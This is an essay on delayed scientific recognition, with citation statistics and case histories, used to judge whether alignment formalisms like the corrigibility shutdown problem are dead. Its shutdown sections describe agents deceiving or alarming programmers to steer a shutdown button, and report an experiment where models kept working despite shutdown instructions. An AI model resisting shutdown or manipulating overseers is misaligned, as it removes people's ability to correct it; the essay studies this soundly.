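# Delayed recognition in science and how long to wait before calling an alignment formalism dead

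## What delayed recognition is, and what it means to call a formalism dead

Delayed recognition is the pattern in which a piece of scientific work gets little attention for years and much attention later. Researchers with an unfashionable idea can use this pattern to read present neglect as a sign of being early. The same reasoning now appears in research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Part of that research develops alignment formalisms, which are mathematical models that define an alignment problem, or a proposed solution, precisely enough to prove things about it. Some critics regard much of this work as a dead end, and one institute that sponsored it closed its team about a decade after taking the subject up. Does the history of late-recognised ideas give a reason to delay such judgements, and if so, for how long?

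### Mendel and the sleeping beauty

The standard example of delayed recognition is Gregor Mendel, who in 1866 published a report on crossing varieties of peas and other plants. Müller-Wille (2018) recounts in *Gregor Mendel and the History of Heredity* that hardly anyone noticed it for thirty-four years, until three botanists, Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak, each claimed in 1900 to have found the same regularities independently. Within a few years biologists treated the paper as the foundation of genetics, but Mendel had died in 1884.

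Bibliometricians, who study science by counting publications and citations, call a paper a sleeping beauty if it is rarely cited for years and then draws a burst of citations. *Sleeping Beauties in science* (van Raan, 2004) identifies these papers by how few citations they get while asleep (an average of at most one a year is deep sleep), how many years the sleep lasts, and how many citations they get in the next four years. The prince is the later paper or author whose citation draws attention to the sleeper, and the awakening is the point at which yearly citations begin to rise sharply. Van Raan took up the subject partly because scientists whose research was being evaluated kept saying that their papers were ahead of their time and would not be picked up for a while. He called this the Mendel syndrome.

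Historians question the legend that the nineteenth century overlooked Mendel's discovery. Robert Olby argued in 1979 that Mendel worked in an older tradition of experiments on hybrids, and that geneticists later created a founding myth around him. The rediscoverers disagreed about what Mendel had found, with de Vries crediting him with two laws and Correns with one. Müller-Wille holds that Mendel drew on several lines of nineteenth-century science that rose and declined at different times, so he looks ahead of his time by one and behind it by another. Mendel also corresponded with Carl Nägeli, a prominent Swiss botanist, who spent two months on a reply in 1867. Its drafts survive, and according to *The “Lost” Paper of Gregor Mendel*, an article from the American Society for Cell Biology, Nägeli misread the design of the experiments and hinted that the conclusions went far beyond the data.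 At least one expert, then, had looked at the work and thought little of it during the thirty-four years of missing citations.

### A formalism: the agent that lets itself be switched off

The demand that a machine should let its makers switch it off sounds too simple to need mathematics. The trouble is that an agent can usually achieve more of whatever goal it has by continuing to run, so a capable agent has a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, most of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, turned this into a model with three steps. The agent acts. The programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. The agent then acts once more. Throughout, it maximises the expected value of a utility function, a numerical score for each possible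 course of events. The programmers have one function for ordinary work and another that rewards shutting down, and they must combine the two so that the result meets five conditions:

1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause the press.
4. Any subagents or successors it builds also obey shutdown commands.
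5. Otherwise it pursues the ordinary work.

The obvious combination scores the agent on its work if no one presses the button, and gives it a fixed reward, *c*, for shutting down if someone does. Soares and colleagues proved that if *c* is too low, the agent will give up some reward to prevent a press, and if *c* is too high, it will give up some reward to cause one.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the proof. Suppose the agent's work is worth 10 if the button is not pressed, the agent receives *c* if it is, and the chance of a press is one half. Honest work then has an expected value of 5 + 0.5*c*. The agent can deceive the programmers, which reduces the value of its work by 1 and cuts the chance of a press to one in ten. Deception is worth 8.1 + 0.1*c*, which is better than honest work when *c* is below 7.75. The agent can instead alarm the programmers, which reduces the value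 of its work by the same amount and raises the chance of a press to nine in ten. This is worth 0.9 + 0.9*c*, which is better than honest work when *c* is above 10.25. With these numbers, any reward between 7.75 and 10.25 is safe. Only *c* = 10, the most the agent could have earned with the button unpressed, is safe whatever the odds and however much manipulation reduces the value of the work, because the agent then gains nothing by steering towards either outcome.

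That trick deals with conditions 2 and 3 in the simple case, but not with all five, and Soares and colleagues said they knew of no proposal that did. They did not expect to attach literal buttons to real machines. The model was a small, exact version of a larger question, how to build an agent that accepts correction, for which they introduced the word "corrigibility". This kind of work, which studies idealised agents and aims to produce theorems, is called agent foundations.

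### Ignored, argued against, abandoned

An idea can be out of favour because researchers ignore it, because they argue against it, or because the people behind it give it up. Researchers mostly ignored Mendel's paper, though Nägeli rejected it in a private letter.

Specialists have debated the shutdown problem rather than ignored it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) is a recent example, which criticizes the use of the problem in arguments for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. Thorstad argues that the theorems need substantial further assumptions to support the fears people base on them, and that the technical remedies considerably reduce performance, but does not ask anyone to stop work.

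MIRI's work on agent foundations is an example of abandonment. By MIRI's own account, agent foundations became its focus in 2013, and between 2017 and 2020 it moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy research. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, abramdemski (2024), who had lost a job there, reported that MIRI eliminated the agent foundations team in 2024. The post's title shows that a sponsor can give up on a line of work when its researchers have not. One employee who remained, giving a personal view in the discussion of MIRI's (2025) fundraiser, said that many of the team's ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI.

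Of these, citation studies can detect only neglect. A paper that critics attack in print collects citations from the attacks, and with enough of them it never counts as asleep. Van Raan's procedure excludes self-citations, so it does not directly show when an author gives up on an idea, and a letter like Nägeli's does not appear in citation data at all. Most judgements against alignment formalisms come from people who have read the work, and some come from people who funded it. These people know more about the work than a field that never looked at it, though informed readers can misread, as Nägeli did. How often uncited papers are later recognised is therefore weak evidence about how often ideas recover after experts reject them.

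### Four verdicts

Calling a formalism dead is a verdict, meaning a public judgement that researchers should no longer work on it. The word "dead" covers four different complaints, and evidence that would answer one may be irrelevant to another.

The complaint may be that the formalism is false. This usually means that a theorem holds under its assumptions but not as the general claim people cite it for, and seldom that its proof contains a mistake. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the human. Acting at once and switching off are each worth 0 on average, while waiting is worth 5 because a rational human stops the bad plan and allows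 the good one. It is false in general that a machine uncertain about human wishes will let people switch it off, though a reader might conclude this from the example. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that acting at once can be the better choice if the human makes enough mistakes, and *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits Garber and colleagues with a proof that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown.

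A weaker claim has held up better. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. However much time passes, a verdict of "false" stands until someone repairs the claim in this way or shows that the counterexamples rest on conditions that real cases lack.

A second complaint is that the problem, though well stated and perhaps important, is impossible to solve. A single working construction would refute this. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method that reportedly satisfies conditions 1, 2, 3 and 5 of the shutdown problem, with an extension aimed at the condition on successor agents. If the claim survives scrutiny, a decade without a full solution was weak evidence that none existed.

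An impossibility theorem does not by itself show that a formalism is dead, because researchers can drop one of its premises. In 2024, Elliott Thornley proved from six assumptions that an agent will reliably act to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects after a press. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it tampered with the button. Thorstad points out that some natural replies to the theorem deny this assumption.

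Critics may also accept the mathematics but call it irrelevant to the systems being built. An exchange of this kind took place on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on *Agent foundations* (Alex_Altair, 2025), a post in which a researcher in the field said that it was hard even to see how experiments would bear on the work. An anonymous commenter answered that the field had fixed its basic models well before deep learning took over, and that without experiments nobody could find out whether those models were the wrong ones. Alex_Altair replied that the aim was always to apply the theory, but that after a little over three years there was not yet a theory definite enough to test.

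A successful prediction about existing systems would count against this verdict. For the shutdown problem, the closest thing to one is an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), which Thorstad describes at length. They gave thirteen models, up to the generation of GPT-5, a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that requesting another problem would shut them down. The three most capable models carried on anyway in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply cut that to 2 per cent or less in two of them, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Thorstad is unimpressed, with some reason. The experiment used a single task with nothing harmful at stake, the models had been told to finish it, and DeepMind researchers eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Even a robust result would favour the formalism only if the mathematics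 explained it better than the simpler explanation that the models had received confusing instructions.

The remaining verdict is "too slow to matter". MIRI (2024) reached it about its own programme and the wider field, whose research it said had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". The formalisms could still be true, solvable and relevant. Because the verdict compares the pace of research with the arrival of dangerous AI, the evidence that could overturn it lies mostly outside the mathematics. It could be signs that dangerous AI is further off than MIRI thinks, a halt to its development, or much faster research. Mendel's work was recognised after thirty-four years, so cases like his don't rebut the verdict for someone who expects to need the results within ten.

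### The argument for caution

Put as an argument, the case for holding back runs like this:

1. Researchers sometimes recognise good ideas late.
2. Observers at the time could not tell which ideas these would be.
3. Alignment formalisms are young.
4. So early verdicts on alignment formalisms are unreliable.

Late recognition happens, but a list of famous examples cannot supply its base rate, the share of all comparable cases in which an outcome occurs. Choosing examples because they turned out well is selection on the outcome, and it hides the ideas that deserved their neglect. The anonymous commenter on LessWrong made this objection about mathematics that later found a use. Another commenter, aysja, answered that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a success rate alone leaves out how much the few successes were worth. Counts over whole years of published papers can at least establish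 how often recognition comes late, and Glänzel's *The Myth of Delayed Recognition* calls real cases rare.

Whether observers could have told which work would later succeed is a separate question. If papers with late success had visible features in common, or if the early critics of neural networks and of probabilistic methods in AI made errors that a careful contemporary could have caught, then examining the reasons for a verdict matters more than how much time has passed. Nägeli seems to have misread an experimental design, a mistake that could have been corrected in 1867. The comparison should also include dismissals that turned out to be right.

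MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced the report on corrigibility on 18 October 2014, so the shutdown model is not quite twelve years old, about a third of the age at which Mendel's paper found its readers. But years are a crude measure of how fair a trial an idea has had, because hundreds of people may have worked on a problem in that time, or only a handful. We can use mathematical models of search to calculate how much each further year of failure should lower our hopes.

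The conclusion is stronger than the premises support, even if all three are true. The premises concern ideas in general, many of them unread, while most verdicts that a formalism is dead come from readers who raised specific objections. The most direct evidence is what happened to particular formalisms after someone declared them dead. Even an unreliable verdict may be worth acting on when waiting is harmful, so the disagreement about how soon powerful AI will arrive matters to the argument as much as anything in the history of science.

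## How often ignored papers are later recognised

Estimating how often ignored papers are later recognised requires following every paper published in a given year, including those that never gain recognition. Bibliometricians have done this with databases of up to forty million papers, and they agree more on the numbers than on the terminology. Of the papers that are hardly cited for five years, roughly one in a thousand later becomes well cited, and the odds fall the longer a paper goes on being hardly cited.

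### The first large count

Van Raan made the first large measurement of delayed recognition in 2004, using about 20 million articles published from 1980 onwards. He tested six lengths of sleep, from five to ten years, each starting in the year of publication. He tracked both deep sleep and a less deep sleep, in which an article drew one to two citations a year. An article counted as awake if it drew at least 21 citations in the four years after its sleep, or just over five a year.

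His worked example was the articles published in 1988, of which there were about a million. Of these, 41 slept deeply for ten years and then drew 21 to 30 citations in the next four, and seven more drew over 30, for a total of 48. Another 311 woke from the less deep sleep.

From many counts of this kind he fitted what he called the Grand Sleeping Beauty Equation:

$$N \propto s^{-2.7} \cdot cs^{2.5} \cdot cw^{-6.6}$$

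*N* is the number of sleeping beauties, *s* the length of the sleep in years, *cs* the citations during the sleep, and *cw* the citations in the four years after it. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the equation shows how *N* changes with each of the other quantities. Doubling the sleep from five years to ten leaves about 15 per cent as many sleeping beauties. Doubling the citations during the sleep gives nearly six times as many, because papers cited more during the sleep are closer to ordinary papers. Doubling the citations after the sleep divides the number by almost a hundred.

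The 1988 articles provide a check on that last, very steep term. Among the less deep sleepers, 276 fell into the lowest class of awakening, with 21 to 30 citations. Scaled from that count, the equation gives about 30 articles in the next class and 6 in the one after. Van Raan found 29 and 5.

Only one article in van Raan's study went uncited for ten years and then received more than 60 citations in four years. It was a 1986 paper on supergravity by the physicist Larry Romans, and a 1995 paper by Joseph Polchinski drew attention to it. Van Raan estimated that there were between 100 and 1,000 milder cases a year, which he still considered few compared with a million publications.

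The figure of 48 in a million is the chance that a paper picked at random will sleep for ten years and then wake. A scientist with a neglected paper already knows that it has slept, and needs to know instead how likely it is to wake now.

### Of the papers that slept, how many woke?

*Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) searched some 40.6 million publications from 1980 to 2013. For each search setting, it reports how many papers slept and how many of those later woke, meaning that they averaged at least five citations a year over the ten years after their sleep. The rates below are the number that woke divided by the number that slept.

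| Field and sleep | Papers that slept | Papers that woke | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, at most one citation a year for five years | 1,522,091 | 1,801 | 0.12% (1 in 850) |
| Physics, at most one a year for ten years | 1,035,533 | 389 | 0.04% (1 in 2,700) |
| Engineering and computer science, at most one a year for ten years | 1,155,532 | 367 | 0.03% (1 in 3,100) |
| Chemistry, at most one a year for ten years | 1,168,181 | 265 | 0.02% (1 in 4,400) |
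| Physics, no citations for five years | 653,483 | 71 | 0.01% (1 in 9,200) |
| Physics, no citations for ten years | 330,189 | 3 | 0.001% (1 in 110,000) |

In physics, five more years with few or no citations cut a paper's chance of later recognition to about a third of what it was. After ten years, a physics paper that has been cited occasionally still has a small chance, but one that has never been cited has practically none. Of the roughly one million physics papers that went ten years with few or no citations, 41 later averaged ten citations a year, seven averaged twenty, and none averaged fifty.

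Van Raan and Winnink (2019), in *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research*, examined the citation histories of about 7.2 million papers. They found 5,247 that were rarely cited for five years and then averaged at least five citations a year for the next five, while 4,281,407 were cited as rarely at first but did not reach that average. The rate of later recognition was 0.12 per cent, close to the 0.11 per cent for physics papers judged by the same criteria.

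These rates somewhat underestimate the chance that a paper will ever wake, because van Raan followed papers for a limited time. A physics paper with a ten-year sleep had to appear by 1994 to be in his table, and its citations had to come in the ten years after the sleep. By the same rule, Mendel's paper, which was obscure for thirty-four years, would have counted as one that did not wake.

Van Raan and Winnink counted the medical papers that woke after a sleep of five to twenty years, including each paper only once even if it met the definition for several sleep lengths. They found about 10,000, roughly double the number that met the five-year definition. Even with this doubling, the chance of later recognition stays around a few in a thousand at most.

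They also re-estimated the equation, counting citations over the five years after the sleep, and got exponents of −3.0, +1.8 and −6.1. The exponent on the length of sleep has changed with time. Of the medical papers published from 1980 to 1984, 291 woke after five years and 75 after ten, a ratio of about four to one. For papers from 1998 to 2002, the numbers were 1,568 and 194, or about eight to one. Awakenings after long sleeps have become rarer relative to those after short ones, so ten years of sleep is a worse sign for a paper from 2000 than for one from 1980.

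The share of medical papers that were recognised after being ignored for five years roughly doubled between the early 1980s and the late 1990s. It then stopped rising, and by 2007 it had fallen back to about its level in the late 1980s. Van Raan and Winnink suspect that better access to publications around the world ended the rise.

Papers that wake tend to become highly cited. Of the medical papers from 2000 that woke after a five-year deep sleep, 57 per cent ended among the most cited tenth of that year's medical papers, and 99 per cent among the most cited quarter. These figures are less striking because a paper had to be heavily cited to be included in the group. Citations seldom stayed flat during the sleep, and on average they rose slowly for some years before jumping.

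### The beauty coefficient

All these figures depend on the thresholds van Raan chose. For example, he counts a paper as a sleeping beauty if it averages 5.0 citations a year after its sleep, but not if it averages 4.9. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, argued that such thresholds are arbitrary and that the apparent rarity of sleeping beauties depends heavily on them. They proposed the beauty coefficient, *B*, which has no thresholds and grows with the length of a paper's neglect and the height of its later peak.

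To compute it, find the year in which the paper drew the most citations. Then draw a straight line from its citations in the year of publication up to that peak. The line traces the history the paper would have had if its citations had risen steadily. For each year up to the peak, take the amount by which the paper fell short of the line and divide it by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none. *B* is the sum:

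$$B=\sum_{t=0}^{t_m}\frac{\ell_t-c_t}{\max\{1,c_t\}}, \qquad \ell_t=\frac{c_{t_m}-c_0}{t_m}\,t+c_0$$

Here *t* is the paper's age in years, *c*ₜ is the number of citations it receives at that age, *t*ₘ is the age at which its citations peak, and *ℓ*ₜ is the height of the line at age *t*.

Suppose a paper gets no citations in years zero to nine, where year zero is the year of publication, and then gets 20 in year ten, its best year. The line rises by two citations a year, so the shortfalls are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18 in year nine, then 0 in year ten. They add up to 90, which is the paper's *B*. A second paper, whose citations climb by two a year from zero to the same peak of 20, never falls below its line and gets a *B* of 0, even though it has collected 110 citations by then and the first paper only 20. A paper that spends its early years above the line gets a negative *B*.

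Dividing by each year's citations penalises early attention. If the first paper had drawn two citations in each of its quiet years, its *B* would drop from 90 to 40.5. For a paper with no citations before its peak, *B* is half the peak year's citation count multiplied by one less than the paper's age at the peak. A peak of 20 citations in year 20 would give 190, and a peak of 40 in year 10 would give 180.

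Ke and colleagues use the same line to date the awakening, which they place at the age when the paper's citation history is farthest from the line. In the example, this is year nine, just before the citations arrive.

They computed *B* for 384,649 physics papers and for 22,379,244 papers from the Web of Science, a database of journals in most fields. The Web of Science papers were published between 1900 and 2011 and had each been cited at least once. In both sets most papers scored low, and higher scores became gradually rarer over several orders of magnitude, with no gap between sleeping beauties and the rest. The top 1 per cent began at a *B* of 33.21 and the top 0.1 per cent at about 90.5, so the invented paper with a score of 90 is well inside the top 1 per cent and just outside the top 0.1 per cent. The highest score, 11,600, belonged to Herbert Freundlich's 1906 paper on adsorption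 in solutions, which woke in 2002.

The coefficient was still in use in 2025, when *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* measured delayed recognition with it, again only for papers with at least one citation.

Because *B* has no thresholds, a paper can rank highly without receiving much recognition. A paper that goes uncited until year eleven and then receives seven citations that year scores 35, enough for the top 1 per cent. *B* takes no account of anything after the peak, whereas van Raan would have excluded the paper unless it continued to be cited.

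### Is late recognition rare?

Those who call delayed recognition a myth rely on papers from a single year. In *Better Late Than Never?* (2003), Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs tracked citations up to 2000 for the nearly 450,000 papers that the Science Citation Index listed for 1980. They first found 77 papers with at most one citation in the first three years and at least 100 afterwards. But in some journals an average paper collects about 100 citations over two decades, so several of the 77 were cited no more than the average paper in their journal. They then required at least 50 citations and ten times the journal's average, which left 60 papers. When they required at most two citations in the first five years, only 16 remained.

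A year later Glänzel and Eugene Garfield, who had been writing about delayed recognition since 1970, repeated the figure of 60 papers in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*. That is 1.3 in every 10,000, and they called such papers the exception to the rule. They described the neglect as lasting five years, but in the earlier paper the 60 had passed only the three-year test. The five-year test would have given about 0.4 in 10,000.

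Both figures are shares of all papers published, like van Raan's 48 in a million. The 2003 paper allows a rough estimate of the share of neglected papers that later became highly cited. About 40 per cent of the papers of 1980, or some 180,000, had no citation by the end of 1982. If at least that many papers were neglected and 60 of them became highly cited, the rate was at most one in 3,000.

In the same data, the longer a paper had gone uncited, the less likely it was to be cited by 2000. A little under half of the papers uncited after three years got at least one citation by then, compared with 30 per cent of those uncited after five years and about 10 per cent of those uncited after ten. Only 0.3 per cent of the papers uncited after five years went on to get more than 15 citations, compared with 25 per cent of all papers.

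Combining those shares shows that fewer than four in every thousand papers that ended up with more than 15 citations had gone uncited for their first five years. This is the strongest support for Glänzel and Garfield's claim that scientists cite nearly all significant research within three to five years, though only if significance is measured by citations.

Papers are cited more slowly in mathematics than in biomedical research. A third of mathematical papers from 1980 were never cited in the study period, compared with 13 per cent of biomedical papers. Of the papers that were cited, just under 80 per cent in mathematics and more than 90 per cent in biomedical research received their first citation within five years. In mathematics, whose methods alignment formalisms share, five years without a citation is therefore weaker evidence that a paper will stay ignored. Even so, Glänzel and colleagues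 found that delayed recognition was the exception in mathematics too.

Ke and colleagues argued that their continuous distribution directly contradicted all this. Dashun Wang, an information scientist who was not involved in the study, agreed, telling Cressey (2015), in *‘Sleeping beauty’ papers slumber for decades*, that sleeping beauties were not as rare as researchers had thought. Some of the disagreement may come from differing definitions.

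Part of the disagreement is about the word "exceptional". Glänzel and Garfield use it to mean rare, while Ke and colleagues use it for cases that are separate from ordinary ones, and they found none. A distribution can thin out smoothly and still have very few papers at the far end, as the distribution of human height does. Van Raan had already said in 2004 that his equation described a continuum.

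The estimated frequency also depends on which papers are counted. Ke and colleagues computed *B* only for papers with at least one citation, which excluded 12.8 million of the 35.2 million in their database, including many neglected papers that were never recognised.

Rates from twenty-year windows, on the other hand, underestimate how many papers are recognised in the very long run. Glänzel and colleagues stopped at 2000, so they could not have counted a 1980 paper that was first widely cited in 2005. Ke and colleagues, with more than a century of data, found many papers that became influential more than fifty years after publication. It is hard to know how large the underestimate is, because far more scientists were writing papers in 2002 than in 1906, and an old paper can reach a late peak partly because there are more people to cite it. Van Raan corrected his 2004 counts for this growth,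 but *B* contains no such correction, and Ke and colleagues admitted that comparing papers of different ages was problematic.

When the definitions are compared, the estimates differ less than the debate suggests. About one cited paper in a thousand has a *B* above 90, which takes something like ten years without a citation and then twenty citations in a year. Van Raan's milder definition of a sleeping beauty covers between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 of a year's papers. Glänzel and Garfield, using a stricter standard, found a little over one in 10,000. Their argument is the stronger one for a scientist deciding whether to wait, because that decision depends on how often delayed recognition happens, not on whether there is a gap in the distribution. Even Filippo Radicchi, one of Ke's co-authors, told Cressey his guess was that a paper with no citations after ten years would never have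 any.

### Could awakenings be chance?

Citations might arrive largely at random. If so, some papers would go uncited for years and then be cited often by luck, and the late attention would not be evidence that the early neglect was a mistake. Burrell (2005), in *Are “Sleeping Beauties” to be expected?*, tested this possibility with a stochastic model in which citations arrive by chance at some underlying rate. According to the summary in Simkin and Roychowdhury's *A mathematical theory of citing*, he found that ordinary chance should produce some of these sleeping beauties.

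Simkin and Roychowdhury reached a similar conclusion with a model of how scientists compile their references. Each year in the model, scientists pick about a tenth of their references at random from the previous year's papers and copy the rest, also at random, from those papers' reference lists. In a simulation, one paper's citations rose and fell in the ordinary way, while another paper drew few citations for ten years and then took off. In such a process, two papers of equal merit can have very different citation histories.

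In the model, authors find older work only through recent reference lists, so a paper that nobody cites for a year can never be cited again. The model can produce a sleeper with a trickle of citations, but not a paper like Romans's, which had no citations for ten years and then received 64. Simkin and Roychowdhury also found that they could match real citation data closely only by giving papers different degrees of "fitness", a built-in advantage in attracting citations.

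Ke and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the highest *B* scores. They randomly reshuffled the citations among the physics papers, keeping each paper's total and letting no paper cite a later one. The highest *B* was 30 in the reshuffled network and 1,722 in the real one. A preferential attachment model, in which new papers cite old ones in proportion to the citations the old ones already have, also failed to produce the high scores. Ke and colleagues left open whether a more elaborate model could do better.

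Luck is therefore a reasonable explanation for many mild awakenings but a poor one for the most extreme. Most awakenings are mild. Of the 1,801 physics papers that woke after five years, only 204 averaged ten or more citations a year. Chance might explain many of the other nine-tenths, so the rate of 0.12 per cent probably overstates how often a field discovers that it has overlooked something.

### Attention, merit and truth

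A low rate of delayed recognition could mean that few ignored papers are good or that scientists miss most of the good ones. Suppose that a million papers are ignored and 1,000 of them are later recognised. Perhaps only 1,000 were good and scientists found them all, or perhaps 20,000 were good and scientists found one in twenty. Neglect would be an excellent guide to worth in the first case and a poor one in the second, but the citation counts would be identical. The truth is probably closer to the first case, since most papers report modest results that few people would need. But that is a judgement about quality, and no citation database contains the evidence for it. The rates can therefore help scientists estimate whether their neglected papers will find readers, but they are much less help in judging whether the papers deserve them.

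An awakening also does not prove that a paper was right. In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics was an incomplete theory. Their paper is fourteenth on Ke's list, with a *B* of 2,258 and an awakening in 1994. Experiments have ruled out the kind of completion they hoped for, in which nothing done in one place can instantly affect another. Physicists cite the paper for the puzzle it posed. They had hardly ignored it in 1935 either, since Niels Bohr published a reply within months.

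Citations are also a loose measure of what scientists have read. Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated, from the way misprints spread between reference lists, that authors had read only about a fifth of the papers they cited. An idea can also be in constant use while its source goes uncited. Simkin and Roychowdhury point out that hardly anyone who uses Euler's gamma function cites Euler. Inventors may also pick up a paper before scientists do. Of the 5,247 medical papers that slept for five years, 313 were cited in patents during that time.

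Ke's tables also include Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 paper on the perceptron, an early neural network. They date its awakening to 2001, well after neural networks first came back into favour in the 1980s. The mismatch between citations and attention is likely to be larger for alignment formalisms, because researchers publish and dispute much of the work on forums that the Web of Science does not index.

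## Which papers are recognised late, and what brings them back

These rates may not apply to a neglected alignment formalism. They are averages over all papers, and some kinds of work may be recognised late far more often than the rest. To judge whether alignment formalisms are among them, we need to know which papers were recognised late and what brought them back.

### Where late recognition happens

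Ke and colleagues sorted the 0.1 per cent of papers with the highest beauty coefficients by the subject of the journal. General physics and general chemistry headed the list, and journals that cover all the sciences, such as *Nature*, came third. Mathematics and statistics were both in the top twenty, but computer science was not.

These figures are only weakly encouraging for a mathematical subject, because they are each subject's share of the sleeping beauties, and a subject that publishes more papers will have a larger share even if each paper is no likelier to wake. Van Raan's counts are closer to the chance that a given paper wakes. After ten years with few or no citations, papers in physics, in chemistry, and in engineering and computer science woke at rates that differed by less than a factor of two. Among those fields, at least, a neglected paper's field makes little difference to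 its odds of waking.

Mathematics and statistics also supply some of the most doubtful cases. In 1901 Karl Pearson published the idea behind principal component analysis, a method for summarising many variables in a few. By Ke's measure the paper woke in 2002, but Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* (2023) notes that every basic statistics course taught the method by then. Ronald Fisher's 1922 paper on what became Fisher's exact test appears to wake in 2006, although statisticians had used the test throughout the century. In both cases, as with Euler's gamma function, the late rise in citations may reflect only a change in citing habits.

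There is firmer evidence about where the late citations come from. For about 80 per cent of the 1,000 papers with the highest coefficients, at least three-quarters of the citations came from journals in other subjects. Papers with lower coefficients drew a much smaller share of their citations from other fields. The top 1,000 are one in 22,000 of the papers that Ke and colleagues scored, and were selected for their extreme awakenings. The pattern is therefore good evidence about where extreme awakenings come from, but it doesn't show how many ignored papers would be useful to another field that never finds them.

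Whole topics can also wake at once. Five of the nine top sleeping beauties in the physics journals concern a single theory of magnetism in manganese compounds. They were published between 1951 and 1960, and all five woke in 1994. Ke and colleagues suggest that a premature topic may fail to attract attention even when well-known scientists introduce it.

### Two awakenings

Larry Romans's 1986 paper, the most extreme case in van Raan's first count, is about supergravity, a family of theories that combine Einstein's gravity with supersymmetry. Supersymmetry is a proposed symmetry between matter particles and force-carrying particles. Romans built a version of type IIA, a ten-dimensional supergravity, with an extra constant that acts as a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space. The theory was unattractive because ordinary flat spacetime does not solve its equations and every solution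 Romans found broke all of the supersymmetry.

*Dirichlet-Branes and Ramond-Ramond Charges*, which Polchinski wrote in 1995, showed that D-branes, surfaces on which open strings can end, carry a kind of charge that string theory needed but no known string state had. D-branes of different dimensions couple to different fields, and in type IIA theory the eight-dimensional one required a field that physicists had overlooked. The field is easy to miss because it has no waves, but it can take a constant value that acts as a cosmological constant of undetermined size. Polchinski called this surprising and noted that Romans had partly anticipated it. He thanked his colleague Andy Strominger for pointing him to Romans's paper. Van Raan, who had comments from both Polchinski and Romans, thinks Strominger probably remembered the paper because Romans had worked at the same institute in Santa Barbara.

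Other physicists began using the old theory almost at once. Later in 1995 Bergshoeff, Green and colleagues, in *The IIA super-eightbrane*, rewrote Romans's equations so that his constant could differ from one region of space to another, with eight-dimensional branes as the walls between regions. These solutions kept half of the supersymmetry, which removed one of the theory's old defects. *Hibernators, their awakeners and the roles of subsequent authoritative citers* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) reports that Romans's paper collected 80 citations from 1995 to 1999 and had 358 in total by July 2017. *Dirac branes for Dirichlet branes* (2019) calls the connection between the branes and his constant well known.

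Polchinski had already found the missing field when he learned of Romans's paper, and Mendel's rediscoverers claimed to have reached his regularities on their own. In cases like these, researchers get the idea even if everyone has forgotten the original paper, so the neglect does less harm than its length suggests. Losing the original would still have meant extra work for Bergshoeff and colleagues, who started from Romans's complete theory and would otherwise have had to construct one.

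The first paper to cite a sleeper is not always the one that makes it famous. Hu and colleagues also followed a 1980 paper by T. Lis on a compound containing twelve manganese atoms. Only 19 later papers cite both it and the 1987 paper that ended its sleep, whereas 436 cite both it and a 1993 paper by Sessoli. Hu and colleagues examined only four sleepers, too few to tell how common this is.

Wayne Zachary's 1977 paper was rediscovered for a different reason: its data made a good test for new methods. Zachary, an anthropologist, studied a university karate club that split in two after a dispute. He recorded which members were friends outside the club and proposed a model of how information flowed between them to explain who ended up on which side. The paper got little attention for almost thirty years. In 2002 Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman published a method for detecting communities in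 networks, meaning groups whose members have many links to one another and few to outsiders. To test it they needed a network whose true groups were known, and they used Zachary's club. Other network researchers adopted the same test, and Ke and colleagues date the awakening of Zachary's paper to 2005.

Network scientists mainly wanted the paper for its data. Zachary had proposed an explanation of how small groups break up, but the late citations are poor evidence that anyone came to accept it.

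### What had been missing

Some papers go unnoticed because the tools to use them do not exist yet. Osamu Shimomura reported the green fluorescent protein of a jellyfish in 1962 and later admitted that he had known of no use for it. Thirty years later biologists cloned its gene, and in 1994 Martin Chalfie and colleagues used the protein as a glowing marker inside living organisms. Works in Progress gives two other causes: there is no theory to make sense of the result, or the paper is published where the right readers never look. Patents sometimes bring a neglected paper back. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, reports van Raan's finding that 16 per cent of the "sleeping beauties" in physics, as papers recognised late are called, were rediscovered when patents mentioned them. In medicine, van Raan and Winnink found that patents had cited a fast-growing share of sleeping beauties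 before scientists took notice of them.

Researchers neglected Thompson sampling, a method now used in machine learning, without refuting it. William R. Thompson proposed it in 1933 as a way to divide patients between two treatments while still learning which was better. The rule gives each treatment with the probability that it is the better one, judged by the results so far. Suppose that treatment A has cured three patients out of four and treatment B one out of two, and that every cure rate seemed equally likely at the start. The probability that B is better is then 2/7, so the next patient receives B with probability 2/7. As results accumulate, the probability that the worse treatment is better shrinks towards zero, and the rule almost never chooses it.

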